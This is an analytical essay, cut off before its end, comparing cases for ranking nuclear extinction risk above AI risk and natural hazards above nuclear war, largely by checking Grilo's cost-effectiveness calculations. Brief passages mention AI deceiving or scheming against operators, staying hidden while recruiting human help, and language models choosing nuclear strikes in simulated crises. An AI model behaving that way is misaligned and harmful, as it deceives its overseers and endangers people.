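# Nuclear over AI, or natural over nuclear: comparing two cases for reordering extinction risks

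## Three kinds of extinction risk and how priorities are set among them

Extinction risk is the probability that no humans remain. Researchers divide its possible causes into human ones, such as nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control, and natural ones, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, which can cool the whole planet. Much of this research comes out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and labour do the most good, so researchers ask where the next grant should go as well as how likely each cause is to lead to extinction. They usually rank AI first, nuclear war second and natural events last.

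The usual ranking puts AI risk first, nuclear risk second and natural risk third, but a donor who can fund one more project might depart from it in two ways. The nuclear-over-AI case holds that reducing nuclear extinction risk should sometimes come before reducing AI extinction risk. The natural-over-nuclear case holds that reducing natural extinction risk should sometimes come before reducing nuclear extinction risk. Vasco Grilo, who writes on catastrophic risk, argued in February 2024 that the nuclear-over-AI case is much the weaker of the two. Judging his claim requires knowing which kind of risk is at issue, what makes a project a priority, and how much more modest the word "sometimes" makes each claim.

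### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

Even the term "extinction" is used in different ways, and some forecasting tournaments count a population below 5,000 as extinct. Existential risk is broader. It is the probability of extinction or of any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse from which the survivors never recover or a tyranny that never ends. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in a paper that Grilo (2024) excerpted in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several candidate definitions because it is "not completely clear what this notion amounts to". A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but does not necessarily cause extinction. A common threshold is the death of a tenth of everyone alive within five years.

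A war can fall under one of these headings or all of them. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of the non-profit 80,000 Hours' guide to high-impact careers, compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if we count only people now alive, but far worse if we also count everyone who might have lived later, because none of them would exist.

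That difference can reorder a ranking even when the hazards themselves stay the same. In an invented example, there is a 1 in 10 chance this century of a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity. One such war in a million kills everyone, and one in a hundred leaves survivors who never rebuild. A giant comet has a 1 in 100,000 chance of arriving, and nobody survives it. As a global catastrophe, the war is 10,000 times likelier than the comet. The comet is the greater extinction risk, at 1 in 100,000 against 1 in 10 million for the war. But the war is the greater existential risk, because the chance that survivors never rebuild raises its total to about 1 in 1,000, 100 times the risk from the comet.

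An estimate of existential risk from one threat can't be directly compared with an estimate of extinction risk from another. This matters particularly for nuclear war, which may be far more likely to kill most people than to kill everyone.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Spending the next dollar on the bigger risk isn't necessarily best. Donors need to know marginal cost-effectiveness, which is how much the next dollar would reduce risk, rather than how much the average dollar has reduced it so far. Nobody can observe this directly, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which develops a method that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving first devised, breaks it into three quantities that people may be able to estimate.

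Importance, which 80,000 Hours calls scale, is the good that solving the whole problem would do. For extinction risk, that is the size of the risk. Tractability, or solvability, is the share of the risk that a given amount of extra money or work would remove, and the framework sets that amount at a doubling of current effort. Neglectedness is how little people already spend. Multiplying the three gives:

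*risk removed per extra dollar = size of the risk × share of it that doubling the budget would remove ÷ current budget*

Dividing by the current budget accounts for neglectedness. Doubling a $1 million field costs $1 million and doubling a $1 billion field costs $1 billion, so if either doubling would remove 5% of its field's risk, a dollar removes a thousand times as large a share of the risk in the small field. The formula gives the average return over the whole doubling. 80,000 Hours expects returns to diminish roughly logarithmically, meaning that each successive doubling solves about the same amount. In that case, the first extra dollar achieves about 1.4 times as much as the formula implies, but this correction is the same for every problem and so doesn't affect comparisons between them.

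Defining the units this way guards against double counting. Someone working from loose impressions may call a field tractable because it still has cheap opportunities and neglected because nobody has taken them, which counts the same fact twice.

An invented example shows how a small risk can win.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction this century | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Current spending | $1 billion | $2 million |
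| Share of the risk that a doubling removes | 10% | 5% |
| Share removed per extra dollar | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 40 million |
| Extinction risk removed per extra dollar | 1 in a trillion | 2.5 in a trillion |

Risk B is a hundred times smaller than risk A, and doubling the effort spent on it reduces it less. But an extra dollar removes 250 times as large a share of B as of A, which more than makes up for B's smaller size, so the next dollar should go to B. In general, the next dollar should go to a risk a hundred times smaller whenever it would remove more than a hundred times as large a share of that risk.

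But if returns diminish logarithmically, B loses its advantage once its budget reaches $5 million. A donor with $3 million should therefore give all of it to B, while a donor with $3 billion should give almost all of it to A. This difference gives neither donor a reason to revise their estimates of the two risks.

A reversal of this kind is arithmetically possible even across a very large gap in importance. On the scoring scale that 80,000 Hours published with the framework, identifying every dangerous asteroid is rated a million times less important than eliminating the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics. But the spending scale runs from $100,000 a year to $100 billion, also a factor of a million, and the solvability scale covers a further factor of 10,000. Whether any real project scores well enough on these two scales to make up for such a gap is an empirical question, and 80,000 Hours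 warns that its yardsticks for importance are not fully up to date. It is also reluctant to give the highest neglectedness scores, and assumes that at least $1 million is already going to a problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

Under this framework, narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of it. Similarly, a carefully chosen natural hazard could look better than nuclear war as a whole, so someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing where to draw the boundaries. The remedy is to use the same boundary for the size of the risk and the spending on it.

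The other difficulty is indirect effort. Governments and firms often reduce a risk while pursuing something else, as general biomedical research helps with ageing. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort as spending and then lowers the tractability score, reasoning that others will already have tried many of the promising approaches. An analyst may instead count indirect effort as spending, but can't count it for nuclear war and leave it out for AI.

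### The usual ranking

The best-known statement of the usual ranking is a table in *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) go through it with him in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Over the next hundred years, Ord estimates a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, and a 1 in 1,000 chance from nuclear war. His estimates for natural events are 1 in 10,000 for a supervolcanic eruption, 1 in a million for an asteroid or comet, and 1 in a billion for a stellar explosion. He puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000, so by his estimates supervolcanoes account for nearly all of it.

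That total excludes pandemics. Ord estimates the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 and from engineered ones at 1 in 30. He keeps natural pandemics separate because humanity's long survival is weaker evidence about them than about eruptions or impacts, since air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases spread and how many people they kill.

The table lists existential risks, which in Ord's explanation include an irrevocable collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Wiblin, reading the table aloud in the same conversation, introduces the column more narrowly as the chance of human extinction. Ord also dates the catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come well before anyone dies. With an asteroid, that could be the last day on which a deflection mission could still have launched.

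Ord also calls these figures "my own subjective estimates" and keeps them separate in the book from figures he thinks a scientist could stand behind, such as the astronomers' probability that a ten-kilometre asteroid will strike. For example, he gets the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. His estimates also allow for people reacting to the danger. He puts total existential risk at 1 in 6, but at about 1 in 3 if humanity mostly keeps ignoring the threats. A donor who uses his figures to judge importance is therefore using risks that Ord has already lowered to account for a good deal of future work.

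Ord writes in the table's caption that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The forum writer MichaelA found this oddly confident. MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* suggests that uncertainty about whole orders of magnitude may remain appropriate even after years of research. It also points out that Ord never quite specifies which AI catastrophes his 1 in 10 covers, such as whether it includes people deliberately misusing obedient systems. MichaelA's doubt seems the better guide. A threefold error either way would not change the order of AI, nuclear war and natural events, but a hundredfold error could, and the evidence behind the three figures is of very uneven quality.

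Ord discussed his risk estimates again in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He offered no new numbers, explaining that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had changed that much. He said that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes in pandemic and AI risk were mixed. On AI, he thought competition between the largest technology companies had increased the risk and new government attention had reduced it, while the shift from game-playing agents to language models had both good and bad effects.

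Ord's reasons for raising nuclear risk involve more than one of the three factors, since in his account the risk had become both larger and more neglected. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war. New START, the last major arms-control treaty between the United States and Russia, was due to expire in February 2026 with no successor in sight, and Ord thought stockpiles would most likely grow. That mattered to him because he had given a low figure in 2020 partly on the grounds that scientists knew of no way an all-out war with the arsenals of the time could cause extinction. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also left the field. The talk did not revisit asteroids or volcanoes. Taken at face value, the revision slightly strengthens the nuclear-over-AI case and slightly weakens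 the natural-over-nuclear case.

Ord's table ranks threats by size alone. 80,000 Hours tries to account for all three factors in its current list of the world's most pressing problems, and arrives at much the same order. It puts the risk of losing control of powerful AI at the top and war between great powers well below it, and leaves asteroids and supervolcanoes out of the main list. Nuclear war no longer has its own entry because 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) folded it into great power conflict.

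This agreement gives some support to the ordering, but less than it might appear to. 80,000 Hours draws on researchers in the same community as Ord, who has advised it since it was founded. It also says it is "pretty sure" that its ordering is wrong in at least some ways. Since April 2025 it has focused on the transition to advanced AI and stopped actively investigating unrelated problems, so the lower part of its list rests mostly on older research.

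### What "sometimes" asks for

Ranking nuclear risk above AI risk means claiming that, for a typical donor, the best available nuclear project is better than the best available AI project. The claim that nuclear risk should *sometimes* come first is much weaker, because one good project or one donor with unusual constraints is enough to make it true.

*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes measuring neglectedness for each solution rather than for the whole problem, because a problem may receive a great deal of money for ineffective work while an effective approach goes unfunded. A donor can learn little from the total nuclear security budget about whether a particular proposal is short of funds. Similarly, in a field near the top of the ranking, a large budget may already have paid for the best ideas and left the next donor with weaker ones.

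A donor's options may also be constrained. A foundation's charter may restrict it to natural hazards, in which case the strength of AI projects is irrelevant. For people choosing careers, the constraint is usually skill. 80,000 Hours thinks a person may have 100 times the impact in a role that suits them better, which can justify work on a problem that is less pressing in general. An astronomer who can improve the search for comets and has no talent for AI research should probably look for comets, but this gives other people almost no reason to move their money.

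In their weakest form, both departures from the usual ranking are probably true, so it is more useful to compare how large an advantage per dollar the lower-ranked project needs and how often real projects have it. Ord's 2020 figures give a starting point, though they cover existential risk and could mislead about extinction. On those figures, a nuclear project must remove, per dollar, more than 100 times as large a share of nuclear risk as an AI project removes of AI risk. By the same measure, a supervolcano project must beat a nuclear project by a factor of 10, and a project that deals solely with asteroids and comets must beat it by a factor of 1,000.

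## The cases for nuclear over AI and for natural over nuclear

People who want nuclear war to get more attention rarely argue in terms of risk removed per dollar. Most work in arms control or nuclear policy rather than effective altruism, and they complain that governments and donors neglect an existing danger while worrying about one nobody has seen. Politics at NYU's *Denuclearization the forgotten crisis in an age of distractions* (2025), for example, contrasts three major AI summits in five years with a nuclear summit last held in 2016.

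The complaint that AI risk is speculative can also be made about nuclear war. Asteroids and volcanoes have a much longer record of causing extinctions than anything people have built, so someone who ranks known dangers above speculative ones may put natural hazards first.

### Nuclear over AI

At its strongest, the case runs:

1. Nuclear weapons exist, and scientists understand how they could kill most of humanity.
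2. Nuclear war has nearly happened more than once.
3. AI could cause extinction only through a series of steps that nobody has observed.
4. Several routes from AI to extinction run through nuclear weapons, so nuclear work would block part of AI risk too.
5. Private donors give little to nuclear safety, so good projects still lack money.
6. Treaties, hotlines and similar measures have worked before.
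7. So the next dollar should sometimes go to nuclear risk rather than AI risk.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, makes the comparison most directly. RAND is an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American in 2025, he calls pandemics and nuclear war "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads between them. His team at RAND concluded that, to kill everyone, an AI would need to have extinction as its goal, control the physical means, win human help while staying hidden, and be able to carry on without people.

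Nobody has seen an AI with all four capabilities, but Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build one, perhaps by accident. He notes that developers have already observed AI with a capacity for scheming and deception, so the premise that the steps are unobserved still holds for the series as a whole but no longer for every step.

Vermeer also accepts much less of the case than his remark about AI doom suggests. He supports AI safety research, because it also reduces smaller, more certain harms. He thinks that even if an AI fired every warhead in the world, some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities cools the planet. Scientists who understand how a weapon kills can also estimate the limits of its death toll. His argument therefore makes nuclear war look worse than AI as a threat to most people, but not as an extinction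 risk.

The near-misses are better evidence, at least about war. *A New Nuclear Age* (Roberts, 2026) describes the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 as the closest the United States and the Soviet Union came to full-scale nuclear conflict. The other standard example is from September 1983, when a warning system reported incoming American missiles and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm (World Economic Forum, 2018).

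Scott Sagan, co-director of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, told Roberts that the risk of nuclear war had been higher in the past decade than at any time since the height of the Cold War. He cited tensions between North Korea and the United States and the wars in Ukraine and Iran. AI has no comparable record of close calls. The near-misses of 1962 and 1983 are evidence of how easily a nuclear war could start, but they don't show how likely such a war would be to kill everyone, and the risk of extinction depends on both.

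### Where AI risk and nuclear risk meet

Many specialists expect AI to do some of its worst damage through nuclear weapons. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI systems could start a nuclear war by worsening human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

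P. W. Singer, who writes on the future of war, thinks real leaders would never let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. His AI Frontiers article, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), begins with a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time in simulated international crises. Singer argues that elected politicians who handed over the decision would face a public outcry, and that autocrats guard their own power too closely to do so. He adds that armies want AI for finding moving targets, whereas planners choose most nuclear targets in advance.

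Singer expects AI to make people more likely to start a nuclear war, for three reasons. Countries racing to build military AI feel less secure as they spend more. AI-generated deception and errors by AI systems can lead governments to misjudge each other. And AI helps hypersonic glide weapons manoeuvre around sensors, which can cut the time to decide how to respond from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. He wants grants and policy to address these dangers, for instance by regulating hypersonic missiles, rather than the more dramatic fear that an AI will launch a strike by itself.

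If AI makes nuclear war more likely, that supports the nuclear-over-AI case less than it might seem to. An analyst can count the added risk under AI or under nuclear war, but counting it under both would be double counting. Work in either field might also reduce it. A rule against putting AI in command systems and a treaty on hypersonic missiles could both help, and the overlap alone doesn't show which would cost less. Singer's proposal is a reasonable candidate for a nuclear project that does better than some AI projects, but he doesn't estimate its cost or how much risk it would remove.

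Several specialists who stress the overlap between AI and nuclear risk decline to rank the two. Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, writes that they "can no longer be understood or governed in isolation". Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) report in *AI for peace* that the Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders who met at the Vatican in July 2026 urged governments to halt both arms races. Angela Kellett, who began her career in nuclear non-proliferation, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) that AI has "supercharged" the nuclear threat. She sees this as a reason to study how the risks interact.

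If Vermeer is right about what nuclear weapons can do, an AI that starts a nuclear war would cause a global catastrophe, but something else must happen before everyone dies. In a comment on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear war is indirect, because a war could disrupt international cooperation, or lead to the release of bioweapons while weakening defences against them. He therefore thinks nuclear war matters more than its number of direct victims implies, but that concern for future generations favours a focus on AI.

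### Money and proven measures

Nuclear funders are the main advocates of the premises about money and past success. Carnegie Corporation of New York warned in *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) that support for nuclear research and training had dwindled as the dangers grew. The consortium received nearly 500 applications and funded 12, Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) reported. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, thinks funders have severely neglected work on what happens after the first nuclear weapon goes off, such as controlling escalation and ending the war.

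Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026) cites the fall in the world's stockpile from more than 56,000 nuclear weapons in 1981 to about 12,000 today as evidence that work on nuclear risk succeeds. The fall shows that governments can agree to make large cuts. But it doesn't show how much each cut reduced the chance of war, or how much of the fall donors brought about rather than the end of the Cold War.

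Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* supports applied research, unofficial talks between major powers and training for future officials, and says that all three have strong track records. Those records show that the work reaches the small group of people who decide nuclear policy, but not that it changes their decisions.

Treaties are also harder to obtain than they used to be. New START expired in February 2026, as Ord had feared, and Longview says no successor is under negotiation. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, told Roberts that for the first time in about 50 years, the United States and Russia had no major constraints on each other's arsenals. Truthout's *Threat of nuclear war is rising* reports that Alexandra Bell, who runs the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thinks the diplomatic and political tools exist but today's leaders lack the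 ambition and will to use them.

If Bell is right, the premise about proven measures is true but doesn't help much, because a donor can't reduce risk with a treaty that neither side will negotiate. An optimist might reply that now is the time to prepare proposals and keep people talking, so that governments can move quickly when relations improve. Longview funds work based on this reasoning. The approach is reasonable, but we can't judge from past treaties how likely it is to succeed.

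Some of these sources have a financial stake in the answer. Longview and Ploughshares are asking for donations, and Carnegie funds both Bell's organisation and Sagan's centre. They know the field better than most of their critics do, but they are unlikely to say that the money would do more good elsewhere.

Few of the people who supply the premises for these cases draw the conclusions themselves. Salon (2026) comes close, calling nuclear war just as alarming as unregulated AI, "if not more". According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), a Lancet study names both nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as possible but unlikely causes of extinction this century. Most of the specialists worry about war or the collapse of civilisation, and their arguments fit those outcomes better than extinction.

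### Natural over nuclear

The other case concerns impacts and eruptions, and leaves pandemics out. At its strongest, it runs:

1. Impacts and volcanic eruptions have caused mass extinctions, and war never has.
2. A large enough impact could reach every refuge, and a nuclear war could not.
3. NASA has shown that a spacecraft can deflect an asteroid.
4. Hardly anyone funds work on large volcanic eruptions.
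5. A country can do this work without a rival's consent.
6. So the next dollar should sometimes go to natural risk rather than nuclear risk.

Much of the support for the premise about refuges comes from Vermeer, who was writing about AI and doesn't argue for planetary defence (finding and deflecting asteroids). He argues that people are too numerous and too widely spread for nuclear weapons to target them all directly, and that the world's arsenals couldn't irradiate all its usable farmland. Even explosions over the most fuel-dense places on Earth, he writes, would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The ash comparison is between the worst possible war and one of the worst known impacts. It doesn't account for how often either happens, and an impact of that size is extremely rare.

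Grilo accepts that natural risk has a stronger claim than nuclear risk, but he doesn't conclude that additional funding should go to natural hazards. He advises donors who want to reduce extinction risk to choose AI over nuclear war. Someone can therefore rank natural risk above nuclear risk and still rank AI first.

The case is weakened because its premises describe different hazards. NASA's DART mission concerned asteroids. In September 2022, the spacecraft struck Dimorphos, a body about 160 metres across, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. An asteroid ten kilometres across would have roughly 250,000 times the volume, so the test showed that an asteroid can be deflected, but only tested this on one far smaller than those that matter for extinction.

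The shortage of money, by contrast, is worst for volcanoes, and nobody has shown how to stop a large eruption. Ord estimates that supervolcanoes carry a hundred times the existential risk of asteroids and comets, which have the best demonstrated remedy.

The premise about consent is stronger. Astronomers can search for comets and geologists can monitor volcanoes even when the American and Russian governments refuse to talk to each other. But large cuts in nuclear arsenals usually need both governments to agree, and Kimball argues that progress is impossible without sustained talks between the major nuclear powers.

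The premise has exceptions on both sides. A nuclear power could decide on its own to wait longer before it retaliates. Deflecting an asteroid could become a diplomatic problem, since a state that can push one away from Earth might also push one towards it, and a failed attempt could move the point of impact from one country to another. But searching the sky raises neither problem, so the premise holds for at least some of the work.

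### Ranking risks by the quality of evidence

An author on the Effective Altruism Forum has argued for ranking natural hazards above both nuclear war and AI because the evidence for them is better. The approach comes from medicine, where researchers rank types of study by how far doctors can trust them. All the evidence about extinction is much weaker than the evidence from those studies, so the author proposes a different scale, based mainly on what has happened before.

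| Level | Evidence | Hazards at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hazard has made many species extinct | Asteroids; supervolcanoes and other natural climate change |
| 2 | It has made a single species extinct | Infectious disease |
| 3 | It has made a human society collapse | No example given |
| 4 | It has killed a huge number of people very quickly | War; famine |
| 5 | It has a clear mechanism for causing extinction | Nuclear war; gamma-ray bursts; biodiversity loss |
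| 6 | Its mechanism is unclear | AI; nanotechnology; particle physics experiments; geoengineering; cascading global failures |

The author leaves out expert opinion and forecasts because experts and forecasters should be basing their views on this evidence. The author argues that, other things being equal, the risk with better evidence should come first, and concludes that every group working on extinction risk should move some money and careers from nuclear war and AI to planetary defence and supervolcanoes.

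Both cases for changing the usual ranking draw on the idea behind this scale, that precedent should count for more than conjecture. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* opens with a well-known defence of this idea by the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence than do assertions on other matters".

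But the idea weakens the case for nuclear over AI. Nuclear war ranks one level above AI and four levels below asteroids. The levels show only order, so the second gap isn't necessarily four times as important as the first. Still, anyone who prefers nuclear work because nuclear war's mechanism is clearer than AI's has an even better reason to prefer work on asteroids, which have a clear mechanism and have already caused a mass extinction. Ranking risks by precedent would also put natural risks above nuclear war.

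A supporter of the nuclear case could answer that only recent precedents with human victims should count. Wars have killed tens of millions of people within living memory, while asteroids have killed hardly anyone in recorded history. By that test, nuclear war ranks above both asteroids and AI. But the test measures the danger of mass death, so it supports a ranking of global catastrophes, not of extinction risks.

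The placings in the table are also open to dispute. It puts war at level 4 and nuclear war at level 5, but gives the Second World War, which ended with two nuclear attacks, as an example of level 4. The examples of disease killing off a species include the Tasmanian tiger, which hunters killed in large numbers for government bounties.

Supervolcanoes are a more serious problem because they account for nearly all the natural risk in Ord's table. The author's precedents are the mass extinctions at the end of the Permian and Triassic periods, which geologists link to floods of lava that continued, on and off, for hundreds of thousands of years. A supervolcanic eruption is a single explosion that might last days or weeks. Humans lived through one about 74,000 years ago, at Toba in Indonesia. Such an eruption could still be a grave threat, but there is much weaker precedent for it causing a mass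 extinction than for an asteroid doing so.

AI could move further than any other hazard in the table. If it is compared with other new technologies, extinction has no precedent, since people have invented thousands of them and survived them all. There is a strong precedent if AI is compared with the arrival of a more capable species, because humans have driven many other species to extinction. The author asks which past cases should be compared with new technology but doesn't settle the question. Without an answer, a sceptic can keep AI at level 6 and a pessimist can move it to level 1, and the scale gives neither a reason to change their mind.

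Even a correct ranking of hazards by the strength of their evidence wouldn't tell us which is riskiest, because good evidence can show that a danger is very small. Suppose scientists know one hazard has a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction this century. They know little about another, and think there is a 99% chance that it is harmless and a 1% chance that it carries a 1 in 100 risk. The average risk from the second is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times that from the first. Weak evidence is a good reason to distrust the 1% estimate and look for a better one, but it doesn't justify replacing it with zero.

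### Precedent and new technology

For a new technology, a lack of precedent may mean only that there hasn't been time for one. If a disaster strikes at random, at a constant average rate of *r* times a year, the chance of avoiding it for *T* years is *e*^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. So *T* years without a disaster are good evidence only against rates higher than about 3/*T* a year.

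Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, which counts against any natural cause of extinction more frequent than about once in 100,000 years. Two rival powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and 77 years without a nuclear war between such powers count only against rates above about 4% a year. Chatbots have been in wide use for four years, which rules out almost nothing. Even that overstates the evidence about AI, because the calculation assumes a constant rate while the systems keep getting more capable. The forum author acknowledges that the figure for natural hazards has a complication too, because nobody would be here to record a past human extinction.

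The absence of a catastrophe so far is useful evidence about asteroids, weak evidence about nuclear war and nearly worthless as evidence about AI. Someone who ranked dangers by precedent in 1940 would have put the atomic bomb at the bottom, but five years later atomic bombs destroyed two cities. Singer thinks arms races are most dangerous at the start, when leaders don't yet understand the new weapons. If he is right, a danger from new technology may be greatest when it has the least precedent.

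That doesn't justify fearing everything new. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), grant that "by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late". But they point out that governments have to prioritise, and don't worry much about extinction by alien invasion. An argument that applies equally well to AI and to aliens can't help anyone decide which risk to spend more money on.

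Precedent can be used as a prior, a starting probability based on a broad class of past cases, which more specific evidence then raises or lowers. Suppose some piece of evidence is 100 times more likely to appear if AI threatens extinction than if it doesn't. That evidence should raise a prior of 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000, and a prior of 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2. Two people with these priors could agree completely about the evidence and still differ by a factor of about 5,000, because they started from different past cases. Precedent therefore matters a great deal here, but the choice of precedent needs its own argument.

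For new technology, it is fairer to ask for evidence about each step to extinction than for an example of the whole sequence. Researchers can test whether an AI deceives its operators, just as they can estimate how much soot burning cities would produce. Vermeer's comparison of nuclear weapons with the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs is evidence of this kind. If his estimates are sound, they are evidence against nuclear extinction regardless of how much precedent matters. The premise that AI extinction requires steps nobody has seen is less secure, because observing any of those steps would weaken it.

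## The argument that the nuclear-over-AI case is much weaker

Grilo compares the two cases by what a dollar could achieve, not by the strength of the evidence. In a post that the EA Forum's *Nuclear risk skepticism* page dates to 25 February 2024, he calculates that AI leads nuclear war by a factor of 59.8 million, and that nuclear war leads asteroids and comets by a factor of 884. Putting nuclear war ahead of AI therefore requires closing a far larger gap than putting asteroids ahead of nuclear war, and he concludes that the nuclear-over-AI case is much weaker than the natural-over-nuclear case.

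However, the 59.8 million factor compares risk per dollar of current spending, while the 884 factor compares what two particular projects would achieve with new money. His conclusion holds despite this difference only because his estimate of nuclear extinction risk is so low.

### AI against nuclear war

Grilo estimates the risk of human extinction in a randomly chosen year between 2025 and 2050. For AI, he guesses 10^-5, or 1 in 100,000, starting from the typical lifespan of a mammal species. For nuclear war, he combines the record of past wars with a model of famine after a nuclear war and gets 5.93 × 10^-12, or about 1 in 169 billion. By these estimates, the risk from AI is 1.69 million times as large.

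He then brings in neglectedness. By his count, the world spends $4.04 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk and $114 million on AI safety research, so nuclear spending is 35.4 times as high. Multiplying the two gives:

*1.69 million × 35.4 = 59.8 million*

So for each dollar already going to the problem, AI carries 59.8 million times as much annual extinction risk as nuclear war does.

The post states the spending ratio backwards. It says spending on AI risk is 35.4 times spending on nuclear risk, but the dollar amounts listed underneath show the reverse. The post is therefore right to multiply by 35.4. A reader who relied on the sentence would divide instead and get about 48,000.

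One commenter objected to the $4.04 billion figure because philanthropists give only about $30 million a year to nuclear risk and the rest is a guess at government spending. Using $30 million would cut the result sharply, to about 440,000, but AI would still be far ahead because most of the gap comes from the risk estimates.

Grilo made this calculation to advise grantmakers. Those aligned with effective altruism had directed $15.3 million towards nuclear risk, and he thought nearly all of it would have done more good if spent on AI. He argues that nuclear projects would have to be implausibly tractable to make up a factor of 59.8 million. He is clearly right on his numbers. Even if doubling the nuclear budget eliminated nuclear extinction risk, doubling the AI budget would be better value as long as it removed more than one 60-millionth of AI extinction risk.

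### Lobbying against shelters

To compare nuclear war with natural events, Grilo chooses one project for each. The nuclear project is a campaign to persuade the United States, Russia and China to limit their arsenals to about 350 warheads each. In *Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)*, written for the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, which looks for promising causes to fund, Tan (2023) estimated that each dollar spent on the campaign removes 9 × 10^-10 of the expected harm from nuclear war. The estimate came from a week of desk research, and Tan warned that deeper study would almost certainly lower it. Grilo lowers it to 1% of the original.

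Tan also assumes that the campaign removes the same share of extinction risk as of expected harm, which is mostly deaths in wars that leave billions of survivors. Smaller arsenals might do more to prevent the very worst wars than the average one, so this assumption may underestimate the campaign's effect. But he already assumes that a successful agreement would remove 48% of the harm, so correcting for this could at most about double the estimate.

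The natural project is a set of shelters against a giant comet. In *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, Salotti (2022) estimates a 2.2 × 10^-12 chance over the next hundred years that a comet about 100 kilometres across will hit Earth with less than five years' warning. That is too little time to deflect it or to settle another planet, so shelters on Earth are the remaining option. Salotti told Grilo by email that designing and testing shelters good enough to halve the risk would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Grilo takes this to mean $100 billion to $1 trillion and reduces that range to a single figure of $182 billion.

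| | Lobbying for smaller arsenals | Shelters against asteroids and comets |
|---|---|---|
| Annual extinction risk | 5.93 × 10^-12 | 2.20 × 10^-14 |
| Share of that risk removed per dollar | 9 × 10^-12 | 2.7 × 10^-12 |
| Annual extinction risk removed per dollar | 5.34 × 10^-23 | 6.04 × 10^-26 |
| The same, in basis points per trillion dollars | 5.34 × 10^-7 | 6.04 × 10^-10 |

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or 1 in 10,000. A project rated at one basis point per trillion dollars would lower the annual chance of extinction by that much if a trillion dollars were spent on it and every dollar had the same effect. Grilo uses this unit because the effect of a single dollar is too small to read easily. The choice of unit doesn't affect the comparison, so either of the last two rows gives the ratio of 884.

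Most of the factor of 884 comes from the difference in the size of the two risks. On Grilo's figures, nuclear extinction risk is 270 times the risk from asteroids and comets, while a dollar spent on lobbying removes only about 3.3 times as large a share of the risk it targets as a dollar spent on shelters.

The $182 billion figure also has a small problem. Grilo describes it as the result of treating every cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion as equally likely, but his formula uses only the two ends of the range. Averaging over the whole range would give about $391 billion and raise the 884 to about 1,900, a change that hardly matters when the comparison is with 59.8 million.

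### Comparing like with like

Grilo's figure of 59.8 million reflects importance and neglectedness but not tractability, and he doesn't estimate the cost of any AI project. Differences in tractability might therefore still close the 59.8 million gap. His figure of 884 already includes tractability, because it is based on estimates of what lobbying and shelters would achieve.

This is a flaw in the argument, but we can repair it in two ways. One is to add the AI project that the comparison lacks. Suppose doubling AI safety spending, by another $114 million, would remove 1% of AI extinction risk. Per dollar, that would be about 16 million times as effective as Grilo's estimate for nuclear lobbying. For it to be only 884 times as effective, the doubling would have to remove just one part in two million or so of AI risk. A pessimist could believe that, but would have to think AI safety research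 is almost worthless.

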